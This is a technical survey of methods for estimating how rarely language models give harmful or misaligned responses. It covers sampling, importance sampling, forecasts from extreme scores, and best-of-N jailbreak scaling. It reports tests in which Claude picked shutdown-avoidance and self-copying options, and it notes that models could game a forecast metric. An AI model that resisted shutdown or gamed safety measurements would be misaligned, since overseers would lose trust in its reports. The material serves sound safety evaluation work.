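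A safety rate is harder to check in this way. Suppose one surrogate predicts that the held-out model will comply with one harmful request in 10,000, and another predicts one in 100,000. A test of 300 requests would very probably show no failures at either rate, so the developer cannot tell which surrogate to trust without a way to measure responses too rare to appear in a test that small.

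## Estimating the probability of a rare response by sampling

A developer can sample enough responses to a harmful request to tell whether a model complies once in 10,000 tries or once in 100,000. This rate, the elicitation probability, is continuous like a log-probability, but it measures the target behaviour directly, so the developer needs no link function to convert it into a compliance rate for that query. However, rarer responses require more samples.

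### One query, one model, one judge

Let P(*x* | *c*) be the probability that a model writes the response *x* to the query *c*, and let the judge *h*(*x*, *c*) return 1 if the response shows the target behaviour and 0 if not. The elicitation probability is

*p*(*c*) = Σ P(*x* | *c*) *h*(*x*, *c*)

where the sum runs over all possible responses. It therefore includes every wording the judge would count, whereas the log-probability of a fixed answer covers one. A different judge or sampling temperature gives a different value for the same query.

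Rewording a query can also change the estimated probability. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get round the safety training. The rewrites often shifted the estimate by several orders of magnitude. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimate for one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, but the highest estimate among its rewrites was 19%. A low estimate for one query is therefore weak evidence that close paraphrases also have low probabilities, so a forecast for deployment has to cover many queries.

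### The error of plain sampling

The simplest estimate is the share of *n* sampled responses that the judge flags. Dividing its standard error by *p* gives the relative error:

√((1 − *p*)/(*np*))

When *p* is small, the relative error is close to one over the square root of the expected number of harmful responses. If *p* is 1 in 10,000 and *n* is 10,000, the developer expects one harmful response and the relative error is about 100%. There is a 37% chance of seeing none, a 37% chance of seeing one and a 26% chance of seeing more.

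A relative error of 10% requires about 100 harmful responses, or a million samples at this rate. For an event with a probability of one in a billion, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, put the requirement at about 100 billion samples. Telling two rates apart takes fewer samples if they are far enough apart. In 50,000 samples, a model that complies once in 10,000 tries has a 96% chance of complying at least twice, compared with 9% for a model that complies once in 100,000.

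### What a single response misses

Most safety tests take one or a few responses per query. Angell and colleagues found a gap between greedy decoding and 10,000 random samples for Llama-3.1-8B, and it also appeared in the four other models they tested. They used a temperature of 1 and 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT test set, none of which contained a jailbreak (wording designed to defeat safety training).

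| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy response | Queries with at least one harmful response in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With more sampling, the number of queries to which Olmo-3-7B gave a harmful response rose from one to 56. The ranking of the models also changed. Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful responses to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B, but to more after 1,000 samples per query.

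Such a reversal can happen when risk is spread differently across queries. Suppose one model always complies with 2% of queries, another complies with 70% of them once in 1,000 tries, and both always refuse the rest. With one sample per query, the first model complies with 2% of queries and the second with about 0.07%. With 10,000 samples per query, the first still complies at least once on 2% of queries, but the second does so on about 70%.

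### Sampling from a less safe variant

Importance sampling reduces the number of samples by drawing them from a second model in which the behaviour is common, then correcting for the change. If Q(*x* | *c*) is the probability that the second model writes *x*, the definition above can be rewritten as

*p*(*c*) = Σ Q(*x* | *c*) × [P(*x* | *c*)/Q(*x* | *c*)] × *h*(*x*, *c*)

The ratio in square brackets is the weight of a response. The developer samples from the second model, adds up the weights of the harmful responses and divides by the total number of samples. The estimate is right on average as long as the second model can produce every harmful response that the first can.

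Suppose the target model has only two harmful answers to some query, A and B, and otherwise refuses. Its elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000. The developer can choose between two variants, each of which complies half the time.

| Response | Target model | First variant | Weight | Second variant | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer A | 0.00002 | 0.10 | 0.0002 | 0.499 | 0.00004 |
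| Harmful answer B | 0.00008 | 0.40 | 0.0002 | 0.001 | 0.08 |
| Refusal | 0.9999 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.50 | 2 |

With the first variant, 100 samples contain about 50 harmful responses, each with a weight of 0.0002. The estimate is 50 × 0.0002/100, or 1 in 10,000, with a relative error of 10%. Plain sampling would need a million responses to reach the same error.

The second variant complies just as often but almost never gives answer B, which accounts for 80% of the target's risk. In 90% of runs, the 100 samples contain no B, and the estimate is about 0.00002, a fifth of the true value. If one B appears, it adds 0.0008, which makes the estimate about eight times the true value. The average over many runs is still correct, but almost no single run comes close to it.

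### When the weights become unreliable

Yang and colleagues separate these two sources of error. If *r* is the share of the variant's responses that are harmful, the squared relative error is

(1/*n*) × [(1 − *r*)/*r* + *χ*²/*r*]

The first term falls as the variant complies more often. The second term contains *χ*², which measures how much the variant's mix of harmful responses differs from the target's. *χ*² is zero for the first variant above and about 319 for the second. This difference raises the relative error at 100 samples from 10% to about 250%.

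Long responses make a mismatch more likely, because the weight of a response is the product of the probability ratios of its tokens. If the target gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability 5% higher than the variant does, the weight is about 17,000 instead of 1. Responses from reasoning models are even longer. Angell and colleagues suggest extending the method to them by weighting the reasoning and the answer together, but showing the judge only the answer.

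A developer cannot rule out this problem by inspecting the weights. In the 90% of runs with no answer B, every harmful response has the same weight, so the estimate looks stable. Yang and colleagues make the same point about common diagnostics, which measure the spread of only the sampled weights.

Angell and colleagues limit the mismatch by keeping the variant close to the target. They create the variant by changing the model's internal activations so that it refuses less often. They can also blend the variant's token probabilities with the target's, or let the target finish a response that the variant began, in which case every token after the switch has a ratio of exactly 1. They tune these choices on a tenth of the queries and then use one variant for all the queries.

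### How much sampling it saves

With 500 to 1,000 samples per query, Angell and colleagues got estimates that mostly agreed with those from 10 to 20 times as many plain samples (10,000). They found similar results for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and invented facts, with a larger advantage where the behaviour was rarer.

The evidence for this saving covers only probabilities down to about 1 in 10,000, because the reference estimates came from plain sampling, which could not measure anything rarer. Even at 1 in 10,000, the reference has a relative error of 100%. The comparison also left out queries for which the reference was zero. If a query's true probability is 1 in 100,000, about nine in ten reference estimates will be zero, and the rest will usually be ten times too high. The estimate of one in a million for Phi-4 has therefore not been checked directly.

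*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable outside test of the method. Averaging five runs on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples each, it found errors of 31%, 44% and 129% for three kinds of harmful request. But these requests had elicitation probabilities of 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%, which are high enough to estimate by plain sampling. By the formula above, five plain runs of the same size would have had relative errors of about 9%, 7% and 28%. The variant in this test also did little to make harmful responses more common. For the first kind of request, 2.3% of its samples were harmful, slightly fewer than the target model's 2.6%. The result shows that the method depends heavily on finding a good variant, but it is weak evidence about how the method performs at rates of 1 in 10,000.

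Liu and colleagues propose a method that needs no variant of the model. It writes many responses in parallel with the original model and pauses them at intervals. At each pause, it groups the unfinished responses by signs of how they will turn out, copies some from sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones. The copies share their group's weight, so the estimate is correct on average however the groups are chosen. On the same three kinds of request, its errors were 14%, 16% and 26%, not clearly better than plain sampling. On a tiny story-writing model whose stories turned toxic about once in 80,000 samples, the better versions of the method were up to about twice as efficient as plain sampling.

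The grouping method stays more accurate when the judge changes. In another toxic-story test, Liu and colleagues loosened the definition of toxicity until the event was nearly seven times as common, then reused the old samples. Importance sampling gave an estimate 58% too low, because its variant had mostly generated stories that met the stricter definition. The grouping method's estimates were mostly within about 2% of the true value.

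Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events, with probabilities as low as one in a billion. They trained the variant to produce the event more often, with a penalty for departing from the original model. They mostly tested whether a particular token appeared in a text of 10 to 50 tokens, because they could calculate the true probability of that event in another way. They sampled texts and, at each position until the token appeared, added up the probability that it would come next. Every text contributes to this estimate, even if the token never appears. Harmfulness has no equally simple sum, because a judge can usually assess it only once the response is complete.

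On GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with about 120 million parameters, the method used less than 1/800 as much compute as plain sampling, including training, for events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in 100 million. With 128 samples after training, 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in 10 million typically fell within a factor of about 15 of the true probability. The results were weaker for events that required three particular words in any order. Including training, the method used more compute than plain sampling on four of five such events and one-eleventh as much on the rarest, which had a probability of about 4 in a million. Harmful answers can take far more forms than three words in any order, so the larger savings may not carry over to them.

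### Random inputs and single tokens

Much of this work follows *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), which studies a simpler version of the problem. It estimates how often a random string of tokens would make a model choose one particular token next. The model uses greedy decoding, so all the randomness comes from the input. With an elicitation probability, the query is fixed and the response is random.

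Wu and Hilton used models with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of Python code. They measured token probabilities with about 4.3 billion samples and chose target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model, so plain sampling would nearly always have returned zero.

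They compared two approaches. Importance sampling searched for inputs that led to the target token and reweighted them. Activation extrapolation took the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, split each into two parts and combined every first part with every second part, which turned *n* real samples into *n*² artificial ones. This assumes that the two parts vary independently. Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two.

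Wu and Hilton still saw promise in activation extrapolation because it does not have to find an input that triggers the behaviour. They compared the problem to a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input. Finding an input that gives a chosen output is practically impossible, but estimating that output's probability is easy if the scrambling is treated as random.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested the same small models and found that importance sampling often found no input that triggered the rarest tokens, so it estimated their probability as zero. Activation extrapolation tended to give estimates that were too high. The choice between the two depends on which error is worse, since underestimating can hide a real danger while overestimating can waste auditors' time. A third method, which works towards the rare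 event through a series of less rare ones, often did best when both errors counted equally, but activation extrapolation could do better when underestimates counted for much more.

Wu and Hilton acknowledge that single tokens are an unrealistic target, because a developer could filter them out. Their inputs were also unlike real requests, because each token was drawn independently.

### Extending a line between two models

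Another approach also uses a less safe variant but replaces the weights with a fitted line. At each token, the software mixes the scores that the two models give to every word in the vocabulary:

mixed score = *α* × target's score + (1 − *α*) × variant's score

At *α* = 0 the responses come from the variant, and at *α* = 1 they come from the target. The developer measures the compliance rate at values of *α* where compliance is common enough to count, then extrapolates the trend to *α* = 1. On the small open model Qwen 3 4B, the logarithm of the compliance rate was nearly linear in *α* wherever the rate was below about 50%.

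A simplified case gives some reason to expect this shape. If the response depended on a single choice between a complying token and a refusing one, the log odds of complying would be exactly linear in *α*. The log probability would also be nearly linear when the probability is small, because the odds and the probability are then almost equal. Real responses involve many choices, so the line is an observed regularity that may fail for other models.

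Suppose the compliance rate is 40% at *α* = 0.5, 10% at 0.6 and 2.5% at 0.7. Each step of 0.1 divides the rate by four, so the forecast for the target, three steps further on at *α* = 1, is 2.5%/64, or about 1 in 2,600. A few hundred samples are enough to fit the line, but extending it to the target magnifies small errors in the measured rates. With 100 samples per point, a rate of 2.5% means only two or three harmful responses at *α* = 0.7. If there happened to be five, the fitted line would put the target's rate at about 1 in 500.

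The test on Qwen 3 4B took harmful requests that had produced no compliant answers in 100 responses and tried to separate those that produced at least one in 100,000 from those that produced none. Extrapolation did this as well as plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer responses, and it also beat importance sampling. The test measures how well a method ranks requests by risk, so a method could score perfectly and still underestimate every probability by a factor of ten.

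A more basic objection is that the variant may fail in different ways from the target. Suppose the target insults users with one word once in a million responses and with another word once in 100,000, while the variant uses the first word constantly and the second almost never. As *α* falls, only the first insult becomes more common. The line then gives an estimate of about one in a million, when the true rate of insults is 11 times higher. Taking more samples along the line would make this estimate more precise without correcting it. Importance sampling would also miss the second insult in a small sample, but a large enough sample would include it and correct the estimate.

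### When the judge errs more often than the model

All these methods count the responses the judge flags, and when harmful responses are rare, most of those flags can be wrong. Suppose a model gives a million responses, 100 of them harmful, and the judge flags 90 of those. If it also flags more than 90 of the 999,900 harmless responses, most of its flags are wrong.

| Judge's false-alarm rate | Harmful responses flagged | Harmless responses flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
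|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which would be excellent for most purposes, raises the measured rate here from 1 in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a false-alarm rate of 3.2% for a GPT-5.4 judge that compared criticisms in scientific peer reviews. That is a different task, but the same rate here would produce about 32,000 false alarms.

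*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out a standard correction. If the judge catches a share *s* of harmful responses and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless ones, then

true rate = (flagged rate − *f*)/(*s* − *f*)

With *s* = 90% and *f* = 0.1%, this turns the reported 0.109% back into 0.01%. But the developer has to know *f* very precisely. If people check 10,000 harmless responses and find that the judge flagged 10, the 95% confidence interval for *f* runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The corrected rate could be anything from zero to about 0.07%. Measuring *f* precisely enough to estimate the true rate to within 10% would require checking more than ten million harmless responses.

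Reading only the flagged responses takes people much less work. In the second row of the table, they would read 1,090 and keep 90.

False alarms by the judge could inflate the finding that Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 74.0% of queries within 10,000 samples. A judge that wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000 would produce at least one false alarm for 63% of queries, even with a perfectly safe model. The results for Olmo-3-7B suggest that the judge's error rate was lower. For 82% of queries, it flagged none of that model's 10,000 responses, so if its false alarms were spread evenly, their rate was at most about 2 in 100,000. At that rate, about 68% of queries would still have drawn a truly harmful response from Llama-3.1-8B. But the judge may have made more mistakes on Llama-3.1-8B if that model's answers were harder to classify than plain refusals.

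The problem remains with importance sampling. In the example with the first variant, a harmful answer has a weight of 0.0002 and a refusal has a weight of 2. One wrongly flagged refusal among 100 samples therefore adds 0.02 to the estimate, which is 200 times the true probability. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, this would happen in about 5% of runs. A person can catch the error by reading the flagged responses with the largest weights. False alarms affect extrapolation between two models less, because it measures compliance where it is common and false alarms are a small share of the flagged responses.

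Missed cases are harder to find. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of fault in automated transaction agents. It points out that, without separate human checks, a reported rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate. In the table's example, 10 of the nearly one million responses that the judge passes are harmful, so a person would have to read about 100,000 of them to find one.

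## Forecasting from a small test to a large number of queries

A developer who has estimated the elicitation probabilities of 1,000 test queries still needs to know how the model will behave when users send it millions of queries, some of them far riskier than any in the test. In this section, scale refers to the number of queries rather than the scale of the model.

### Extending the ten highest scores

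Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, forecast the risk of those unseen queries from the riskiest queries in the test. They first convert each query's elicitation probability *p* into a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log *p*)

The score rises with *p*. A probability of one in a million gives −2.63, 1% gives −1.53 and 50% gives 0.37. The score can take any value, so a forecast score always converts back into a probability between 0 and 1.

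The second step is to sort the queries and keep the ten with the highest scores. Each of these gets an estimated survival *S*, the fraction of all queries that would score higher. In a test of 1,000 queries, *S* is about 1 in 1,000 for the top score and 1 in 100 for the tenth. Jones and colleagues then fit a straight line to the ten points:

log *S* = *a*ψ + *b*

The slope *a* is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples, gives a reason to expect a line. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum approaches one of three types. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, log *S* is close to a straight line at high values. Jones and colleagues chose this type partly by analogy with pretraining, where the logarithm of the loss falls steadily with the logarithm of training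 compute. They reasoned that searching through more queries for a risky one resembles running more steps of optimisation.

The last step extends the line. Let *Q* be the score that one query in *n* exceeds. Its survival is 1/*n* by definition, so

log(1/*n*) = *aQ* + *b*, which gives *Q* = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*

The matching elicitation probability is e^(−e^(−*Q*)). (The published solution has log *n* − *b* in place of log *n* + *b*, a slip in the sign.)

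Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries and the fitted line has *a* = −6.456 and *b* = −21.557.

| Number of queries *n* | Score that one query in *n* exceeds | Elicitation probability at that score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 | −2.27 | 1 in 16,000 |
| 10,000 | −1.91 | 1 in 870 |
| 100,000 | −1.56 | 1 in 110 |
| 1 million | −1.20 | 1 in 28 |

The ten fitted points lie between the first two rows, and the other three rows are forecasts. Each tenfold increase in *n* adds 0.36 to the score. With the sign error, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 99.4% instead of 0.9%.

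Ten points do not determine the slope very precisely. The probability for 100,000 queries would be 1 in 350 if the true increase per row were 30% smaller than the fitted one, and 1 in 46 if it were 30% larger.

### Three measures of deployment risk

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among *n* queries. The forecast is the value in the last column of the table.
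- **Behaviour frequency** is the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. In the example, about one query in 120,000 exceeds 1%.
- **Aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one failure when the model gives one response to each of *n* queries. It equals 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

Aggregate risk can be high even if no single query fails often. In the example, if the line holds for all the riskier queries, the average elicitation probability is about one in 1.3 million. The chance of at least one failure is then below 0.1% in the test, about 7% in 100,000 queries and a little over half in a million. Even the riskiest query in that million fails only about once in 28 tries. Nearly 90% of the average comes from queries riskier than the one-in-1,000 level, and a test of 1,000 queries would not contain most of them. Averaging the test queries' probabilities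 would therefore usually give a figure that is far too low.

### How accurate the forecasts were

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results on larger sets from the same pool. In most of these experiments, *p* was the probability of a fixed sentence or keyword, because sampling responses to every query would have taken far more compute. The worst-query forecasts covered two Claude models, each before and after post-training.

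For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries and extrapolated from it, which they call the log-normal method. It uses more data than the straight-line fit, but its forecast of the extremes depends mostly on ordinary queries.

| Forecast | Average error, straight line | Average error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
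| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in powers of ten, so an average error of 1.7 means that forecasts of worst-query risk were off by a factor of about 50, and 2.4 means a factor of about 250. The straight line is clearly better, but a factor of 50 is a wide margin of error when deciding whether to release a model. The errors were also uneven. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

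Increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 reduced the error in worst-query risk from about 2.0 to 1.3, whereas the log-normal method hardly improved. Part of the error came from which queries happened to be in the test set. When Jones and colleagues averaged the forecasts of behaviour frequency from many random test sets, the error fell by half, to 0.4, but a developer with a single test set cannot do this.

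The direction of the error matters too, since a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The straight line underestimated worst-query risk in 34% of cases and the log-normal method in 72%. An unbiased method would do so in about half, so the straight line tends to overestimate risk. That helps a developer who wants a safety margin, but it caused problems in a separate experiment that used the forecasts to choose between a cheap and an expensive model for generating test queries. The forecasts identified the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was more often better. Jones and colleagues note that the overestimates grew as the forecasts extended to larger numbers of queries.

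A smaller experiment measured something closer to the real target behaviour. Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a substance's keyword. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability in sets of up to 10,000, with an average error of 0.17, a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the highest probability in deployment would equal the highest in the test gave an error of 0.47. Forecasts are most useful to a developer when no test query has a probability above 0.5 but some deployment query does. The forecast exceeded 0.5 in 75% of these cases. This figure doesn't count false alarms, where the forecast exceeded 0.5 but the true maximum did not.

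These errors are smaller partly because the failures were more common and the forecasts covered a shorter distance. With 100 responses per query, an elicitation probability much below 1% is usually estimated as zero. Sampling also tends to bias the ten highest estimates upward, because they will include some queries that failed more often than usual by chance. A developer could use the samples better by stopping early on queries that have little chance of reaching the top ten, as Jones and colleagues suggest, and giving the remaining samples to the leading candidates.

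### Forecasting misaligned choices

The same method can forecast what a model will choose when nobody is trying to misuse it. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts that set up Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an assistant in fields such as sales, law and medicine. They gave it two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. In one question, updates require temporarily shutting the model down, and it can resist or accept. Each system prompt is treated as a query, and *p* is the probability that the model picks the misaligned option.

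The average error for the worst system prompt was 0.06, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. These errors are small partly because many of the probabilities were already high in the test set, and a probability near 1 has little room to rise. When no test prompt had pushed the probability above 0.5, the errors were 0.19 and 0.28. The gap between the methods was larger for behaviour frequency, the share of system prompts that would make the model prefer the misaligned option, with errors of 1.05 and 4.10. The two methods did about equally well when Jones and colleagues combined the probabilities from ten questions into one measure.

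The test had 107 questions, all written by a language model. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's choice between two given options may not match what it does in an open-ended task. An accurate forecast of these answers is therefore only weak evidence of how often the model would resist a real shutdown.

### When the highest scores are a poor guide

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the method independently and separated its error into three parts. The first is noise from fitting a line to a handful of scores. With ten points, this noise tends to make the forecast too high, because the top score in a test is on average rarer than the method assumes. This is consistent with the results of Jones and colleagues, whose forecasts also tended to be too high.

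The second part comes from curvature. The forecast is too high if scores rise more slowly among rarer queries than the line predicts, and too low if they rise faster. The tails of many familiar distributions, including the normal and log-normal, are curved in this sense.

The third part arises when the test lacks a whole kind of query. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a style of request that the model handles badly. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of this kind, while a deployment of a million will contain about 100. If the test contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries. Those scores may still form a perfectly straight line, so no check on the quality of the fit would reveal that the dangerous kind is missing.

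Schwarzer and Niekum found large forecasting errors on real users' prompts. Using prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of users' conversations with chatbots, they measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven open models they tested, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose because its error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60. In the experiments of Jones and colleagues, errors were usually in the other direction, with forecasts that were too high, even though they extrapolated much further. One possible reason for the difference is that a single language model, following one set of instructions, wrote most of Jones and colleagues' queries about dangerous substances, so those queries may have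 varied less than real users' prompts do.

Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tuned models with the forecast error as part of the training loss, so that the highest scores in a small test would better predict the highest scores in a large set. A version that altered the model as little as possible reduced the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2. But a model could learn to lower its scores without becoming safer, for example by producing the offensive word later in its reply, so they recommend also checking the model with measurements not used in training.

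### More attempts at the same queries

Query volume also grows when someone repeats the same request. For a single query, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts. If the elicitation probability is 1%, the chance that every attempt fails is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. When this chance is averaged over a set of harmful requests, it often falls much more slowly, as a power law.

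Differences in difficulty between queries explain this. Suppose 60% of queries have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10, 24% have 1 in 100, 9.6% have 1 in 1,000, and so on, with each group 40% as large as the one before. About 24% of the queries have produced no harmful response after 100 attempts, about 9.5% after 1,000, and about 3.8% after 10,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts elicits harmful responses from roughly one more group, leaving 40% of the previous remainder. Since 10^(−0.4) is 0.4, the remainder is proportional to *N* to the power −0.4, even though each query's chance of having produced no harmful response falls exponentially.

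Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues proved in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) that a power law requires this kind of distribution, in which the number of very hard queries shrinks as a power of their elicitation probability. They found the expected pattern in data on mathematics problems and harmful requests, except for Llama 3 8B, whose average fell faster than a power law. Every request had succeeded against that model within the available attempts, so there were no very hard queries to slow the decline.

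In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), this becomes a forecasting method. Feng and colleagues assume that elicitation probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. After *N* attempts, the queries that have not yet succeeded are mostly those with *p* below about 1/*N*. Under a Beta distribution, the share of such queries is roughly proportional to *N*^(−α). If ASR(*N*) is the attack success rate with *N* attempts per query, then for large *N*

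1 − ASR(*N*) ≈ *C* × *N*^(−α)

where *C* depends on α and β. The developer makes *n* attempts at each query, estimates α from the number of successes on each, and uses the measured ASR(*n*) to remove *C*:

1 − ASR(*N*) ≈ (1 − ASR(*n*)) × (*n*/*N*)^α

Suppose 100 attempts succeed on 30% of queries and α is 0.4. The share of queries still unbroken after 1,000 attempts is 0.70 × 0.1^0.4, or 0.28, so the forecast success rate is 72%. It would be 65% if α were 0.3 and 78% if α were 0.5. A larger α means faster growth, although one remark in the paper states the opposite.

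Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests with twelve combinations of attack, model and judge. When it used 100 attempts per query to forecast the success rate at 1,000, its average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The simpler method is a weak baseline because it treats each query's observed success rate as exact, so it assumes that a query with no successes in 100 attempts can never succeed. In the example above, its forecast could not rise above 30% however many attempts the attacker made. An average error of 1.66 points is still small for a tenfold extrapolation, but in five of the twelve combinations the true success rate was above 98%, where a large error was unlikely. The new method's largest error was about 6 points.

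Researchers disagree about whether the power law continues at larger numbers of attempts. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, find that under stronger attacks it can give way to a faster, exponential decline in the share of queries still unbroken. They expect this when even the safest queries keep some minimum chance of failure. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the power law was never fixed, because its exponent drifts upwards as attempts increase, and that the exponential decline may only reflect small data sets. In a set of a few hundred queries, the hardest query eventually accounts for nearly all the attacker's remaining failures, and the chance that any single query remains unbroken always falls exponentially. If either objection is right, a forecast with a constant α will underestimate the attacker's success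 when extrapolated to far more attempts, though the error may be too small to notice for a tenfold increase.

The methods of Jones and colleagues and of Feng and colleagues depend on opposite ends of the distribution of elicitation probabilities across queries. Jones and colleagues' straight line requires accurate probabilities for the riskiest queries, because these determine the worst case among new queries. Feng and colleagues' power law depends on how many queries are extremely safe, because these are the last to fail under repeated attempts. A test that measures one end well may give little information about the other.

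### Whether test queries resemble deployment

Both methods assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries in deployment. Jones and colleagues changed the number of queries but not their source, and Feng and colleagues describe their fitted values as properties of the chosen query set. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that the probability of a severe behaviour is defined only for a specified distribution of prompts. They estimated how often twelve models would produce extremely long responses to artificially generated prompts, and the estimates varied substantially with how they generated the prompts. They present their figures as a controlled way of comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

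A developer can make test queries more like those in deployment by sampling past traffic or running a small trial release, as Jones and colleagues propose. But past traffic becomes less representative as users find new applications and attackers change their requests in response to the model's refusals.

Even small changes in wording can matter. The rewordings that Angell and colleagues tested often changed a request's elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. A test set with one wording per request could therefore miss the riskiest queries even if it covered every subject users will ask about.

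The same experiment also gives some support to forecasting. Angell and colleagues randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 reworded queries to a test set and the rest to a deployment set. They used the test set to estimate the share of queries with an elicitation probability above a given threshold, then used that share to forecast the chance that at least one of *n* new queries would be above it. The forecasts closely matched the results on the deployment set.

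This was a fairly easy test because the deployment set was only a little over twice as large as the test set. Also, with 25 rewordings per request and a random split, nearly every request would have had versions in both sets. The result suggests that a developer who samples many wordings of a request can forecast the risk from further wordings of it. The experiment did not test forecasts for requests on subjects that the developer never included.

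When a forecast covers far more queries than the test, even a slight mismatch between the test and deployment queries can make it badly wrong. Schwarzer and Niekum proved that two distributions of queries can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their riskiest queries, once the deployment is large enough. In one of their experiments, a model had to keep a password secret from users trying to extract it. When the test contained only the mildest kind of attempt and the deployment set contained the other kinds, the squared forecast error was more than four times as large as when both sets came from the same mixture.

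Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most about three orders of magnitude. Going from a test of 1,000 queries to a deployment of a billion covers six, and nobody can score a billion queries in advance to check whether the line stays straight. A developer can check this as the deployment grows by refitting the line to new traffic. Jones and colleagues suggest this kind of monitoring, which also reduces the mismatch between test and deployment because the new queries come from actual users.

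## Measuring the effort needed to produce or remove a behaviour

A developer can retrain a model and measure how much training it takes to make it misbehave, or to make it stop. Forecasts based on query volume instead estimate how often the model will fail without retraining. Whereas an ordinary safety test measures the rate of a behaviour at a fixed level of effort, here the developer chooses a target rate, such as 50% compliance with harmful requests, and records the training examples, steps or computing power needed to reach it. Effort has no upper limit, so it can still differ between models whose rates are all 0%.

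### Two models that both score zero

Suppose a developer fine-tunes two models on examples of compliance with harmful requests and tests them along the way.

| Fine-tuning examples | Compliance rate, model A | Compliance rate, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 3% | 0% |
| 100 | 50% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 50% |

An ordinary test covers only the first row, where the models look the same. But model A needs 100 examples to reach 50%, and model B needs 1,000.

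Real measurements are less exact. If a developer tests B after 100, 900 and 2,000 examples, and B first reaches the target at the last test, the developer knows only that the number of examples needed lies between 900 and 2,000. If a model never reaches the target within the budget, the developer has only a lower limit on that number. Leaving such models out of a fit would remove the most resistant ones, so the fit has to treat each result as a range.

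If anyone can download a model's parameters, the amount of retraining needed to make it comply measures a real threat, because users can retrain the model themselves. For a model behind a commercial interface, this amount is only a surrogate for how often the model complies without retraining. If model B needs more retraining than model A, B seems further from complying, but a developer would need a link function to work out how often either complies without retraining.

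The amount of retraining needed to restore removed knowledge can differ greatly between methods. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. On the initial tests this worked about as well as safeguards added after pretraining, but the filtered models withstood over ten times as much retraining. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) confined biology knowledge to certain parameters of a small model during training and then deleted those parameters. Returning the model's loss on biology to the baseline took 92 million tokens of retraining, compared with 13 million for a method that suppresses knowledge by fine-tuning.

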